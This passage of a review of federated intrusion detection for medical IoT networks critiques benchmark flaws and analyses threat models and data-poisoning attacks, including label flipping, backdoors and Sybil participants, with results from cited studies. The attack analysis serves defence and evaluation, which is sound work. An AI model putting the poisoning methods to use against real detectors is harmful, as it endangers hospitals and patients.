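FedMamba-IoMT does not have the highest published score. Its abstract says it surpasses all earlier federated detectors, but its own comparison lists 99.80% on CICIoMT2024 for FedMedSecure, an earlier system by some of the same authors. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide. In the same comparison, a federated detector by Torre and colleagues has an accuracy of 97.31% but an F1 score of 92.69%.

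*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (Haider, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for the Internet of Medical Things but tests it on two general datasets, CICDDoS2019 and TON-IoT, which include no medical devices. It reports accuracies of 99.66% and 99.95%, with macro-F1 scores almost as high. The system diverts suspicious traffic to a honeypot, a decoy machine that records what an attacker does. The honeypot's average precision was only 0.51 on one dataset and 0.49 on the other, which suggests that about half of the diverted traffic was harmless.

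Studies commonly use general datasets. Kumar and Jerlin (2026), in *Intelligent defense at the edge*, reviewed 114 studies of detectors for the Internet of Things and found that the most used datasets were CICIDS2017, TON-IoT, CICIoT2023 and BoT-IoT, none of which is medical.

*Big Data-Driven Federated Learning Model for Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection* (Alaskar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 99.93% with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Its data is a table from Kaggle, where anyone can publish datasets, and includes a "confidence score" column. The team used this column to derive another, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the correct answer. The confidence score looks like the output of an earlier detector, and a detector on a real network would not receive the answer along with the traffic. The paper presents the derived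 column as a success and does not mention removing it before training. Its abstract says the team validated the results on other datasets, but its conclusion leaves this to future work.

### What a model can learn by mistake

Duplicate records are the simplest way for a test to become too easy. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) audited CICIoT2023, the Canadian institute's dataset for ordinary Internet of Things devices. Of its 46,775,660 usable records, 54.8% were exact copies of others. Tolay's counts imply that about 59% of the records have at least one identical copy and that a duplicated record appears about 14 times on average. In a random 80/20 split, if a test record has one other copy, there is an 80% chance that the copy is in the training data. If it has 13, at least one is almost certain to be there. A model can then score well on these records by memorising them.

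Tolay removed the duplicates, along with records that had identical values but different labels. The audit did not cover CICIoMT2024, but that dataset may well have the same problem, because it comes from the same institute, has similar columns and also contains a lot of repetitive flood traffic.

The mix of traffic in CICIoT2023 is also far from that of a normal network. Floods in the DoS and DDoS categories make up 89% of its records, benign traffic 2.3%, and password-guessing attacks 0.03%.

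Addresses are another shortcut. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, tested this on WUSTL-EHMS-2020, for which other researchers have reported near-perfect results. *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) cites a detector with 99.9% accuracy on it, for example. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and then took away groups of columns:

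| Columns available | Attacks caught | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.00 |
| No device identifiers | 55.4% | 0.84 |
| No device identifiers or TCP flags | 49.4% | 0.81 |
| Vital signs only | 64.8% | 0.73 |

The most important column was the sender's MAC address, a number that identifies a device's network hardware. The model had largely learned which machine the attacker used in the laboratory, which would be useless against a real intruder using a different machine. Without the address, the model missed about half of the attacks but still had a macro-F1 above 0.8. A model can therefore have a fairly high macro-F1 and still have poor recall for attacks.

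A running packet counter also helped the model. The whole dataset comes from one session, so the counter tracks time, and the model could learn when the attacks took place. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins did not reproduce the exact settings of earlier studies, so they can't say how much of any particular published score came from such shortcuts.

The labels in intrusion datasets can be wrong. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, explains that researchers usually label traffic by the time of an attack and the addresses of the attacker and the victim, so ordinary traffic between the two machines during that time can be labeled as an attack. The survey also found datasets with incorrect timestamps, or with events at times that contradict the documentation, and labels based on wrong times are wrong too.

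### What happens on another network

FedMamba-IoMT's scores don't show whether it would work at a new hospital, because in each experiment the participants' traffic and the test data came from the same laboratory. A better test is to train the detector on one network and try it on another without further training.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, did this with two of the datasets that Al-Sharo and colleagues used. They trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset and tested them on Gotham 2025 and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, a recording of an industrial control network. Only a few kinds of information were available in all three, so the models had 16 simple inputs: four TCP flags, the protocol, and whether each port number was low, medium, high or absent. The ranges below cover all four models, with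 benign and malicious traffic in natural proportions on the two new networks:

| Test data | Share of attacks | Precision | Recall | F1 for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset, as in training | | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gotham 2025 | 10.6% | 0.11–0.18 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.18–0.28 |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 7.3% | 0.05–0.07 | 0.67–0.98 | 0.09–0.13 |

On the industrial network, 7.3% of all flows were attacks, but at most 7.2% of flagged flows were attacks, so staff would have done as well checking flows at random. A decision tree had the best recall there, catching 98% of attacks, but only because it also flagged about 99% of benign traffic.

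Hakim and colleagues found that the decision tree relied most on the absence of a destination port, which applied to 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% on the industrial network. They had replaced exact port numbers with broad categories to prevent the models from memorising ports, but the models still learned a cruder version of the same shortcut.

These models were much simpler than FedMamba-IoMT, and none was federated. The industrial dataset has no TCP flags, so four of the 16 inputs were always zero there, but the models also failed on Gotham, where the flags were available. A richer set of inputs might transfer better, although the same 16 were enough for an F1 of 0.97 on familiar traffic.

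Other researchers have found similar drops with other data. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest reached 95.08% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on TON-IoT, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it was trained on either dataset and tested on the other. Bilal, Ul Islam and colleagues compared detectors on three datasets, including Edge-IIoTset, in *Dataset-centric evaluation of federated intrusion detection models in IoT networks* (2026). Hakim and colleagues report that models in that study lost up to 30 percentage points of macro-F1 when moved from one dataset to another, even though their inputs excluded addresses and ports.

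A comparable test on medical devices is now fairly easy to set up. Petrakis, Doménech Fons and colleagues (2026), in *CICIoMT2024 + IoMT-TrafficData*, converted both medical datasets to a common format, with 8,011,534 rows that each summarise 100 packets. Their ready-made split mixes the two sources, but each row is labelled with its original dataset, so researchers can train a detector on the Canadian laboratory's data and test it on the Portuguese laboratory's. This would be a harder test than dividing one laboratory's data into ten parts, although neither dataset comes from a hospital.

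### Most alarms may be false

Suppose a hospital's network carries 1,000,000 flows in a day and 100 of them are malicious. The detector catches 99% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of only 0.5%:

- Of the 100 malicious flows, 99 set off an alarm.
- Of the 999,900 benign flows, about 5,000 do.
- The share of alarms that are real is 99 / (99 + 5,000), or about 2%.

This detector's accuracy is 99.5%, almost the same as FedMamba-IoMT's. On any network, if p is the share of flows that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

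precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The same detector would look almost perfect on some benchmarks. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) examines a dataset in which attackers inject false MQTT messages. These messages account for 486 of the 396,914 flows in the relevant recordings. With the recall and false-positive rate held constant, the formula gives:

| Traffic | Share of attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
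|---|---|---|
| CICIoT2023 | 97.7% | 99.99% |
| MQTT injection recordings | 0.12% | 20% |
| The hospital above | 0.01% | 2% |

For half of this hospital's alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 benign flows.

In practice, staff would not have to look at 5,000 separate alarms. Software can combine alarms about the same device, and a detector can wait for several suspicious flows before reporting anything, much as DÏoT did with packets. This works well for floods, which produce thousands of flows, but is less useful against an attacker who sends a single malicious command.

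Detectors may also raise false alarms during medical emergencies. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins used heart and pulse recordings from intensive care to train a model to distinguish emergencies from sensor faults and falsified readings. It achieved a high F1 of 0.97 on falsified readings, but of 92 ten-second recordings of real emergencies, it identified two correctly and classified 71 as attacks. The model used vital signs rather than network traffic and was trained on few emergencies. Still, the result shows that a model can score highly on detecting attacks while misclassifying most recordings of emergencies as attacks.

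### Does a hospital gain by joining?

To show whether a hospital benefits from the shared detector, a study would have to compare it with a detector the hospital trained alone, testing both on later traffic from that hospital. Al-Sharo and colleagues compare federated methods only with each other and with published results for pooled data. They do not report how well any of the ten participants would have done alone.

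Alaskar and colleagues compared local with federated training, and their logistic regression had a test accuracy of 99.93% in both cases. The suspicious confidence column makes these figures hard to interpret, but they show no benefit from federation.

The comparison between federated and locally trained detectors depends heavily on the test data. A Dirichlet split can leave a participating hospital with no port scans in its training data. A detector trained by that hospital alone would do badly on a test set that contains every attack, and the federated detector would easily outscore it. The federated detector would protect the hospital if a port scan came later, but if none ever did, the hospital might have been better off with a detector that fitted its own devices more closely.

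A hospital with little data would probably benefit most from joining a federation, as DÏoT's gateways with little data did. Hakim and colleagues' results suggest that it would also need local examples. When they added 14,805 labelled records from the Gotham network to the training data, their decision tree's F1 on that network rose from 0.17 to 0.64. Their small convolutional network did not improve with any amount of local data they tried. A hospital that joins a federation should therefore expect to label some of its own traffic and test whether this helps.

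### On a gateway and in a hospital

FedMamba-IoMT takes 1.23 milliseconds to classify one record, so it can process about 800 records per second if it handles them one at a time. Al-Sharo and colleagues measured this on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and acknowledge that the figure does not apply to the much weaker chips in medical gateways.

The model's size is less of a concern. At the stated 0.52 megabytes, six participants exchange 6.2 megabytes with the server per round, or 310 megabytes over 50 rounds. Even if the model is actually three times as large, a hospital's internet connection could easily handle the traffic.

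Hakim and colleagues' models are much smaller, at 4.7 to 7.9 kilobytes, and need less than half a millisecond per record, but they failed on unfamiliar networks. Kumar and Jerlin say that researchers often test detectors on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi and the Jetson Nano, and one team has run trust-weighted federated training on Raspberry Pis. Such tests can show that a detector fits on a gateway, but not that it would keep up during a flooding attack while the gateway also forwards patients' readings.

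Explaining an alarm can take far longer than raising it. Tolay timed a common method that calculates how much each column contributed to a verdict. Explaining 5,000 records took 1.5 seconds with XGBoost, a tree-based model, and 701 seconds with a random forest. A gateway that had to explain thousands of false alarms a day would need the faster combination of method and model, or could explain only some of the alarms.

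Al-Sharo and colleagues say that testing on real hospital traffic and on gateway hardware would require a separate study. The other new systems in this section were also tested on public datasets. Among the federated detectors described so far, DÏoT has come closest to a field trial, with a week in a few homes.

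## Who could attack the training, and what would they control?

An attacker could influence the shared detector by controlling a device on a ward, a gateway, an entire hospital or the server that combines the updates. Many experiments assume that 10% to 40% of participants are malicious. Such a share is implausible in a federation of millions of phones, but in a federation of ten hospitals, breaking into one is enough to reach 10%.

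### What each attacker can read and change

| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Possible attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised device behind an honest gateway | Its own traffic | The traffic it sends, which the gateway may train on | Data poisoning, evasion |
| Compromised gateway or hospital | Local traffic and labels, and the current shared model | Records, labels, record counts and the update itself | Data poisoning, update poisoning, evasion |
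| One attacker posing as many participants | The current shared model | Many updates at once | Update poisoning with a large share of the votes |
| Curious or corrupt server | Every update, unless encryption hides it | If corrupt, the model each hospital receives | Spying on participants, replacing the detector |
| Outsider | Little more than whether an attack gets through | Traffic sent from outside | Evasion, and data poisoning if the gateway trains on that traffic |

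A compromised device is easy to overlook as a threat because the hospital and its gateway both follow the training protocol. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues consider an attacker who knows exactly how DÏoT works but controls only devices. These devices send small amounts of malicious traffic, which the honest gateway learns to treat as normal. The attacker can also connect their own device, so a visitor who got one onto a ward's network might not have to hack anything.

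An attacker who controls the gateway or the hospital's training server can do much more than one who controls a device, because they can send any numbers as the update. A device affects the update only through training, which limits how far it can push each parameter. Researchers call a participant that sends arbitrary updates Byzantine, a term that also covers honest participants that send nonsense because of a fault.

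In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants. Inventing ten hospitals would be difficult, since the members of a federation normally know each other. But if the participants are gateways or wearables, someone who can register new devices might add hundreds.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, estimated what this would cost. They assumed that a hacked device costs $1 and that only one in 100 runs the right app and holds real data. They also tested a mixed attack, which takes over a few real participants, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to fake participants. With 20% of participants malicious, the results on a set of photographs in ten classes were:

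| Attackers | Cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 compromised participants | $20,000 | 10.6% |
| 1 compromised and 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so compromising one real participant and using some synthetic data did almost as much damage as compromising 200 real participants, at about an eightieth of the cost. This was despite the server using the median of the updates instead of their average as a defence. Mozaffari and colleagues add that an attacker with suitable public data would not need to compromise a real participant at all. The public recordings of medical devices might work for this, though imperfectly.

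Researchers often assume that the server is an "honest-but-curious" adversary. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) defines this as a server that combines the updates correctly but tries to extract private information from them. It notes that the participating organisations may also want to spy on each other.

A corrupt server doesn't have to follow the training procedure. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) describes one that sends different parameters to different participants and learns about their data from their responses. It could use the same method to give one hospital a useless detector and the others a good one.

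Hospitals may have to trust the server. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 people with experience of federations between organisations. Every deployment in the study had a single trusted coordinator, usually the member that led the consortium. If that member is a hospital, an intruder there might gain control of both a participant and the server.

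An outsider has the least power over training. Busnel and Lavaur list the communication channel as another possible target, since anyone able to alter messages in transit could replace an update. Encryption and authentication should normally prevent this.

### What the attacker might want

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the detector worse at everything. If its accuracy falls sharply, the hospitals will probably notice and return to an earlier model. A small drop is harder to spot. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that operators whose model could have reached 85% accuracy may believe that 80% is the best it can do. Ward staff would see no difference until the detector missed an attack.

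An attacker with a specific plan may prefer to make the detector miss one kind of attack, which can leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged. A detector that missed every password-guessing attack in CICIoT2023 would lose at most 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. An intruder could then keep guessing passwords on an infusion pump without setting off an alarm.

A backdoor is narrower. The detector still catches most password guessing but misses it when the traffic has a feature the attacker chose, such as an unusual packet size. Separate scores for every attack class would not reveal this unless the test data happened to include that feature. (Some researchers use the word more broadly. For Nguyen and colleagues, a backdoor is any malicious behaviour that the detector has learned to accept as normal.)

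The attacker may also want more alarms rather than fewer. Busnel and Lavaur warn that poisoning could cause "alert fatigue". In the previous section's example of a hospital with a million flows a day, raising the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2% would increase false alarms from about 5,000 to 20,000 a day.

False alarms are more dangerous if the network responds to them automatically. Suppose poisoning has made the detector mistake a bedside monitor's normal messages for a flood, and the hospital's software disconnects any device the detector flags for flooding. The monitor may still show readings and sound its alarm beside the bed, but the nurses' station no longer receives them. If the hospital owns 200 monitors of that model, it could lose contact with all of them within minutes, although none is faulty and the attacker has not touched any of them. For such devices, it is safer to alert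 someone who can check on the patient before the device is disconnected.

Some participants may just want the detector without helping to train it. Al-Sharo and colleagues included these "free-riders" in their tests, along with participants that flipped labels or sent false updates.

### Are 10% to 40% malicious participants realistic?

Al-Sharo and colleagues made 10% to 30% of the participants malicious. *XFED* (2026) tests shares from 1% to 30%, and *PPFPL* (2025) allows for any share below half. *PPFPL* calls this limit realistic for federations of organisations because large organisations have good reputations, but that reason seems to support a much lower limit.

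Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that such shares are unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach a 25% share. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or gain control of a huge network of hacked ones. They would also have to avoid detection and perhaps pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. People with that access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. The team therefore put the realistic maximum at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning, which requires deeper access to each phone.

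At these shares of malicious participants, even plain averaging was fairly robust in the paper's experiments. Data poisoning reduced accuracy on photographs from 86.6% to 85.1%, and update poisoning reduced it to 82.9%. The results on handwritten characters are less clear, since the drop from update poisoning is 10 percentage points in the introduction but about 2 in the results section. With simple defences, such as a cap on the size of each update, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were malicious.

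Much of this robustness comes from selecting participants at random. The handwriting experiment had 34,000 participants, and the server chose 50 for each round. If three of the 34,000 are malicious (about 0.01%), only about 0.4% of rounds include one of them, or roughly two in 500.

The scoring can also overstate how well the model withstands attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the best accuracy it reached in any round, so a model that an attacker ruined in round 300 could still receive its score from round 299. They studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, and they acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a federation with state-of-the-art defences.

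Later research on large federations has produced mixed results. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained detectors for spam text messages and Android malware. Data poisoning by up to 5% of participants lowered accuracy by at most 0.14 percentage points, and update poisoning by up to 1% of them lowered it by at most 1.52 points. These results support Shejwalkar and colleagues, but they too concern general damage.

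Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider it realistic for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of participants, a far larger share than Shejwalkar and colleagues do. They still found that idealised experiments often overstate the danger. Several attacks became unstable or stopped working once the server chose participants at random and their data, computing power and connections varied. By their calculation, an attacker must control 71 of 100 participants to be 99% certain of getting at least four of the ten places in a round.

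Other researchers have designed stronger attacks. The experiments in *BadSampler* (2024) stayed within all the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical. *XFED* simulated 10,000 participants, with 1% taking part in each round. Against SignGuard, a defence that filters suspicious updates, the *XFED* attack had an impact of 22 when 5% of participants were malicious. At 20%, the impact was 73 and the model was nearly unusable. A defence that copes with 0.1% malicious participants may therefore be of little use against 5%.

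### One hospital in ten

In a federation of ten hospitals, randomly selecting participants for each round offers little or no protection. *Defending the Edge* (2025) simulates ten organisations that all take part in every round, and notes that malicious participants then supply a larger proportion of each round's updates. Even if the server chose six of the ten, as in Al-Sharo and colleagues' experiments, a compromised hospital would take part in about 30 of 50 rounds.

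The hospital's weight in the average may also be much more than 10%. In the earlier example with three hospitals, an intruder at hospital A would control a third of the participants but 60% of the weight in the average under FedAvg.

Shejwalkar and colleagues did consider organisations such as hospitals. In a test with 50 organisations, they found that data poisoning had no effect, even with plain averaging and the malicious data concentrated in a few places. But one organisation in 50 is only 2% of the participants, and the test again measured general damage. They dismissed update poisoning as impractical because an intruder would have to stay inside a professionally maintained network for a long time, or a member would have to break its contract.

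Contracts may deter a member hospital from cheating, but not a criminal who has broken into an honest one. All the projects in Kuo and colleagues' interviews operated under contracts, but the researchers note that these provide no additional defence against attacks and only give members legal recourse afterwards.

Professional maintenance is a weak safeguard too, because hospitals are slow to apply critical patches. Shejwalkar and colleagues also distinguish poisoning from large data breaches, which are brief and only steal information, but ransomware gangs alter hospital systems.

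The stronger objection is that attackers may have little motive to poison the training. A gang that has broken into a hospital can demand a ransom immediately, while poisoning takes patience and brings in no money by itself. Poisoning makes most sense for an attacker who wants to reach the other nine hospitals, since one poorly defended member could weaken the detector that all ten use.

Honest hospitals can also send unusual updates because their data differ, which makes a false update harder to spot. In their survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) warn that uneven data make poisoning more dangerous.

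Hospitals also cannot assume that their software will protect them, because only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer an aggregation rule designed to resist malicious updates.

The evidence on poisoning in this section comes from simulations, including Chen and colleagues' study, even though its title says "in the wild". The simulations show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone tries. Public incident reports would be an unreliable guide to how often attacks happen, because a successful backdoor doesn't change the detector's ordinary scores and the hospital may never find out.

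### If breaking in becomes cheaper

These estimates of realistic shares depend on how hard it is to break into devices. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, assume that an attacker controls devices behind fewer than half of the gateways because compromising them "takes considerable effort".

AI tools that find software flaws weaken this assumption, since the search used to require scarce skills and a lot of time. AI may also do some of the programming that Shejwalkar and colleagues expected to require a team of engineers. But the attacker still has to reach the device, turn the flaw into a working attack and remain undetected.

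Manufacturers can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. This helps phones more than hospitals, because phones usually receive updates quickly. Some legacy devices will never receive a patch, and if a hospital takes more than a year to install one, attackers have that long to study it and work out which flaw it fixes.

The number of hospitals that share a flaw may matter more than how hard it is to find. If all ten hospitals use the same infusion pump, one flaw could give an attacker a device behind every gateway. DÏoT's separate models are especially exposed, since every participant training the pump's model would have that pump. The share of poisoned participants could then rise from zero to well over half, and a defence that relies on an honest majority would fail.

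## What can an attacker do by corrupting the training data?

An attacker who corrupts the training data can train the shared detector to ignore one kind of attack or to mistake normal traffic for an attack. The damage in published experiments ranges from almost nothing to near-total failure, depending largely on how many honest hospitals have examples of the same traffic. Some of the most striking figures come from experiments with serious flaws.

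### Label flipping

Label flipping changes the labels of training records but not the traffic data. In a targeted attack, the attacker relabels one class, for instance by marking every spoofing flow as benign, so that the detector misses spoofing but otherwise works normally. An untargeted attack flips labels across all classes and makes the detector worse overall.

Neither version takes much skill. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works, what data the other hospitals have or how the server combines the updates. The hospital's training software runs as usual, so the update can be a normal size, as *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out. Capping the size of updates may therefore do little to stop the attack.

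The attacker needs access to the labels but may not have to edit them one by one. If a hospital's software labels flows by address and time, altering a single rule could mislabel thousands of flows. Labels can also be wrong by accident. When staff overlook part of an intrusion, those flows may enter the training data as benign. *Metrics and Strategies for Adversarial Mitigation in Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection* (Lavaur, Busnel and colleagues, 2023) accounts for such negligent participants, who train on poor data without knowing it.

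A simple calculation shows how many wrong labels it takes to change the detector's verdict. Suppose that all spoofing flows look the same to the model, which gives each a probability p of being spoofing. During training with cross-entropy, each correctly labelled flow pushes the model's score up with a strength of 1 − p, and each flipped one pushes it down with a strength of p. If a share q of the labels is wrong, the model settles where the two forces balance:

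(1 − q) × (1 − p) = q × p, and therefore p = 1 − q

When 20% of the spoofing labels are wrong, the model estimates a 0.8 probability that spoofing traffic is an attack, and the detector still raises an alarm. At 67%, the probability falls to 0.33 and spoofing passes as benign. The outcome changes when half the labels are wrong, but detection usually starts to suffer earlier because real flows vary and the model is less sure of some than of others.

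### When few hospitals have seen an attack

Suppose ten hospitals each hold 1,000 spoofing flows, and an attacker who controls two of them flips the labels on all of their spoofing flows. Then 2,000 of the federation's 10,000 spoofing flows, or 20%, are mislabelled. If only three of the ten hospitals have seen spoofing, again with 1,000 flows each, and the attacker controls two of those three, the same number of wrong labels makes up 67% of the total. The attacker controls two of the ten hospitals in both cases, so a defence described as tolerating up to 20% malicious participants may work in the first case but fail in the second.

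Uneven data can also work against the attacker. If the attacker breaks into two of the ten hospitals at random, there are three possible outcomes:

| Compromised hospitals that have seen spoofing | Probability | Wrong spoofing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 in 15 | 67% |
| One | 7 in 15 | 33% |
| Neither | 7 in 15 | 0% |

The average is still 20%. Uneven data therefore make the result less predictable and help an attacker who knows which hospitals to break into.

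An attacker in a hospital that has never seen spoofing can still add mislabelled spoofing records by launching an attack there, or copying flows from a public dataset, and labelling them benign. If two such hospitals each add 1,000 of these flows to the 3,000 correctly labelled ones, 40% of all spoofing flows are mislabelled. If each adds 2,000, the share is 57%. FedAvg also gives these hospitals more weight because they have more records.

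Ferrag, Kantarci and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs*, compared even and uneven data on Edge-IIoTset, with normal traffic and 14 attacks as separate classes. Their malicious participants labelled 60% of their normal traffic as attacks. With seven malicious participants and three honest ones, accuracy after ten rounds fell from 94.93% to 85.98% on even data and from 94.18% to 30.04% on uneven data. This looks like strong evidence that uneven data magnify the attack, but the last two rounds give opposite answers:

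| Data | No attack, round 10 | Attack, round 9 | Attack, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 94.93% | 7.55% | 85.98% |
| Uneven | 94.18% | 93.99% | 30.04% |

If training had stopped one round earlier, the attack would have ruined the model on even data and hardly affected it on uneven data, so the comparison cannot show which is more vulnerable. The results may have been unstable because the share of wrong labels was close to the tipping point. If all ten participants hold equal amounts of normal traffic and seven of them flip the labels on 60% of theirs, 42% of all normal traffic is mislabelled.

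With three malicious participants out of ten, accuracy in the final round was almost unaffected, at 94.33% on even data and 94.00% on uneven data. But accuracy on even data was only 20.91% one round earlier. A hospital that installs every new version of the shared model could receive a nearly useless one, even if the next version is fine.

A separate test by Ferrag and colleagues, with all the data in one place, fits the calculation above better. When 60% of the normal traffic had attack labels, three types of neural network classified no normal traffic as normal. They labelled so much of it as UDP floods (masses of packets sent without first opening a connection) that only 8% of their UDP-flood labels were right, down from at least 99% before the attack. In a hospital, this would produce the mass false alarms described in the previous section.

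Defences that look for unusual updates also struggle with uneven data, as Lavaur and colleagues point out, and may penalise the wrong hospital. In the example with three hospitals, the only honest hospital that has seen spoofing would send the unusual update. Discarding it would help the attacker by removing the only honest evidence of spoofing from that round of training.

### How much damage does it do?

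Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, carried out an early and influential test of targeted flipping. They used photographs in ten classes, divided evenly among 50 participants, with five taking part in each of 200 rounds. Malicious participants labelled all their dogs as cats. These are the averages of ten runs:

| Malicious participants | Recall for dogs |
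|---|---|
| None | 69.2% |
| 10% | 61.3% |
| 20% | 43.8% |
| 30% | 19.7% |
| 40% | 0% |

At 40%, the model no longer recognised a single dog, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs made up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them should have lowered accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. It fell by 3.9 points instead, probably because the model now correctly identified some cats it had previously mistaken for dogs.

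Recall fell to zero well before half of the labels were wrong. It matters here that dogs and cats are easy to confuse even without an attack. The random choice of five participants per round also matters, because if 20 of the 50 participants are malicious, they make up a majority of those chosen in about 31% of rounds. Random selection would not have this effect in a network of ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

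The attack worked best in the later rounds, since the model could recover if the poisoning stopped early. A federation that keeps training may therefore be able to repair its detector after it finds and cleans a compromised hospital. But Busnel and Lavaur describe attacks that gradually increase the share of poisoned data, so that the model drifts slowly and no single round looks unusual.

Similar attacks have worked on network traffic, including in federations with several layers of servers. *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* (Elmahfoud, El Hajla et al., 2025) reports that label flipping reduced accuracy by 10.53%, from an original 95%, even with very few malicious participants. Most of the damage was in the classes the attackers had chosen. This adds to the evidence that extra layers alone don't protect a federation.

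Other research has found label flipping much less effective. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites a quantitative study in which label flipping often did little harm because averaging diluted the poisoned updates. This is plausible when many honest participants have examples of the class under attack, as in the first version of the spoofing example, but dilution can't help much when few do.

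*Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel, 2025) is a systematic study of these attacks on intrusion detectors. It found that the effects ranged from "severe to highly mitigated", depending on the dataset and on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, and that a federation with uneven data was difficult to protect. A single figure for "accuracy under label flipping" is therefore a poor guide to how another federation would perform. To interpret such a figure, a hospital would need to know at least how many honest participants had the affected class, when the attack began and in which round the researchers measured the result.

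The choice of which labels to flip also matters, because many randomly chosen records have little influence on the model. *Adapt-LFA* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose records with more influence. A gradient measures how a record's error would change if the model's parameters changed slightly, and so how strongly the record influences the model. In the calculation above, a spoofing flow that the model rates as 99% likely to be spoofing has an influence of only 0.01 if its label is correct. If the label is flipped, the influence is 0.99 in the opposite direction.

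This attack reduced accuracy by 10% with a recurrent neural network and 13% with a convolutional one, more than ordinary label flipping did. The researchers also designed it to be hard to detect. In *Defense strategies in federated learning against adversarial attacks*, Rezaei, Taheri and Nowroozi present a similar method that flips only the labels with the greatest impact.

### A forest that outvoted its attacker

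In Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, a federated detector seems to shrug off label flipping entirely, without any special defence. Three participants trained on CICIDS2017, a general dataset of network attacks, and one of them flipped up to 60% of its labels:

| Labels flipped | Attacker's own model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
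| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The reason is that the server pools the participants' models instead of averaging their parameters. Each of the three participants trains a random forest of 100 decision trees, and all 300 trees vote on each flow. As long as the 200 trees from the honest participants agree, they outvote the attacker's 100, whatever those have learned. (Some captions in the paper mention FedAvg, but according to the text, the experiment didn't use it.) Muallem and colleagues expect the attack to do more damage to a detector that averages parameters, and they plan to test one.

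An earlier result on the same dataset suggests that they are right. In *Dependable federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2023), label flipping left a federated detector 84.3% accurate, and a defence raised its accuracy to 97.1%. The 84.3% refers to the shared model, so its similarity to the attacker's 84.33% above is a coincidence.

The vote would not help if two of the three participants were malicious. It can also miss attacks when data are uneven, even if every participant is honest. For example, if only one of three hospitals has ever seen spoofing, the trees from the other two may all vote "benign", so the forest misses it. The experiment largely avoided this problem because it sent 60% of each attack type to one participant and shared out the rest.

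The attacker's own accuracy of 84% is harder to explain. According to the paper's formula, the program reversed a random 60% of the labels, which is equivalent to reversing all of them and then restoring a random 40%. The resulting forest should therefore give nearly the opposite answers to one trained with 40% of the labels flipped, and be right only about 2% of the time. Perhaps the program flipped only attack labels, since the paper also says that the attacker's model learns to treat attacks as benign. This needs checking, because the results come from a single simulation. The stability of the combined forest doesn't depend on the explanation.

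Muallem and colleagues suggest that the server could test each participant's model on a shared set of labelled traffic and identify an attacker by its poor score. But when 20% of the labels were flipped, the attacker's score was only 0.14 percentage points lower than without an attack. If an attacker flipped only the labels of a rare class, the score could fall by even less. The server would also need test data that represent every hospital's network, which Busnel and Lavaur consider impractical in many federations with uneven data.

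### Altered and generated records

An attacker can also leave the labels alone and change the traffic data. In feature poisoning, the attacker alters the columns that the detector relies on most. For example, if floods stand out by their packet rate, the attacker could give some of the flood records a normal rate. The detector may then learn to rely less on packet rate, or to treat a normal rate as a sign of a flood.

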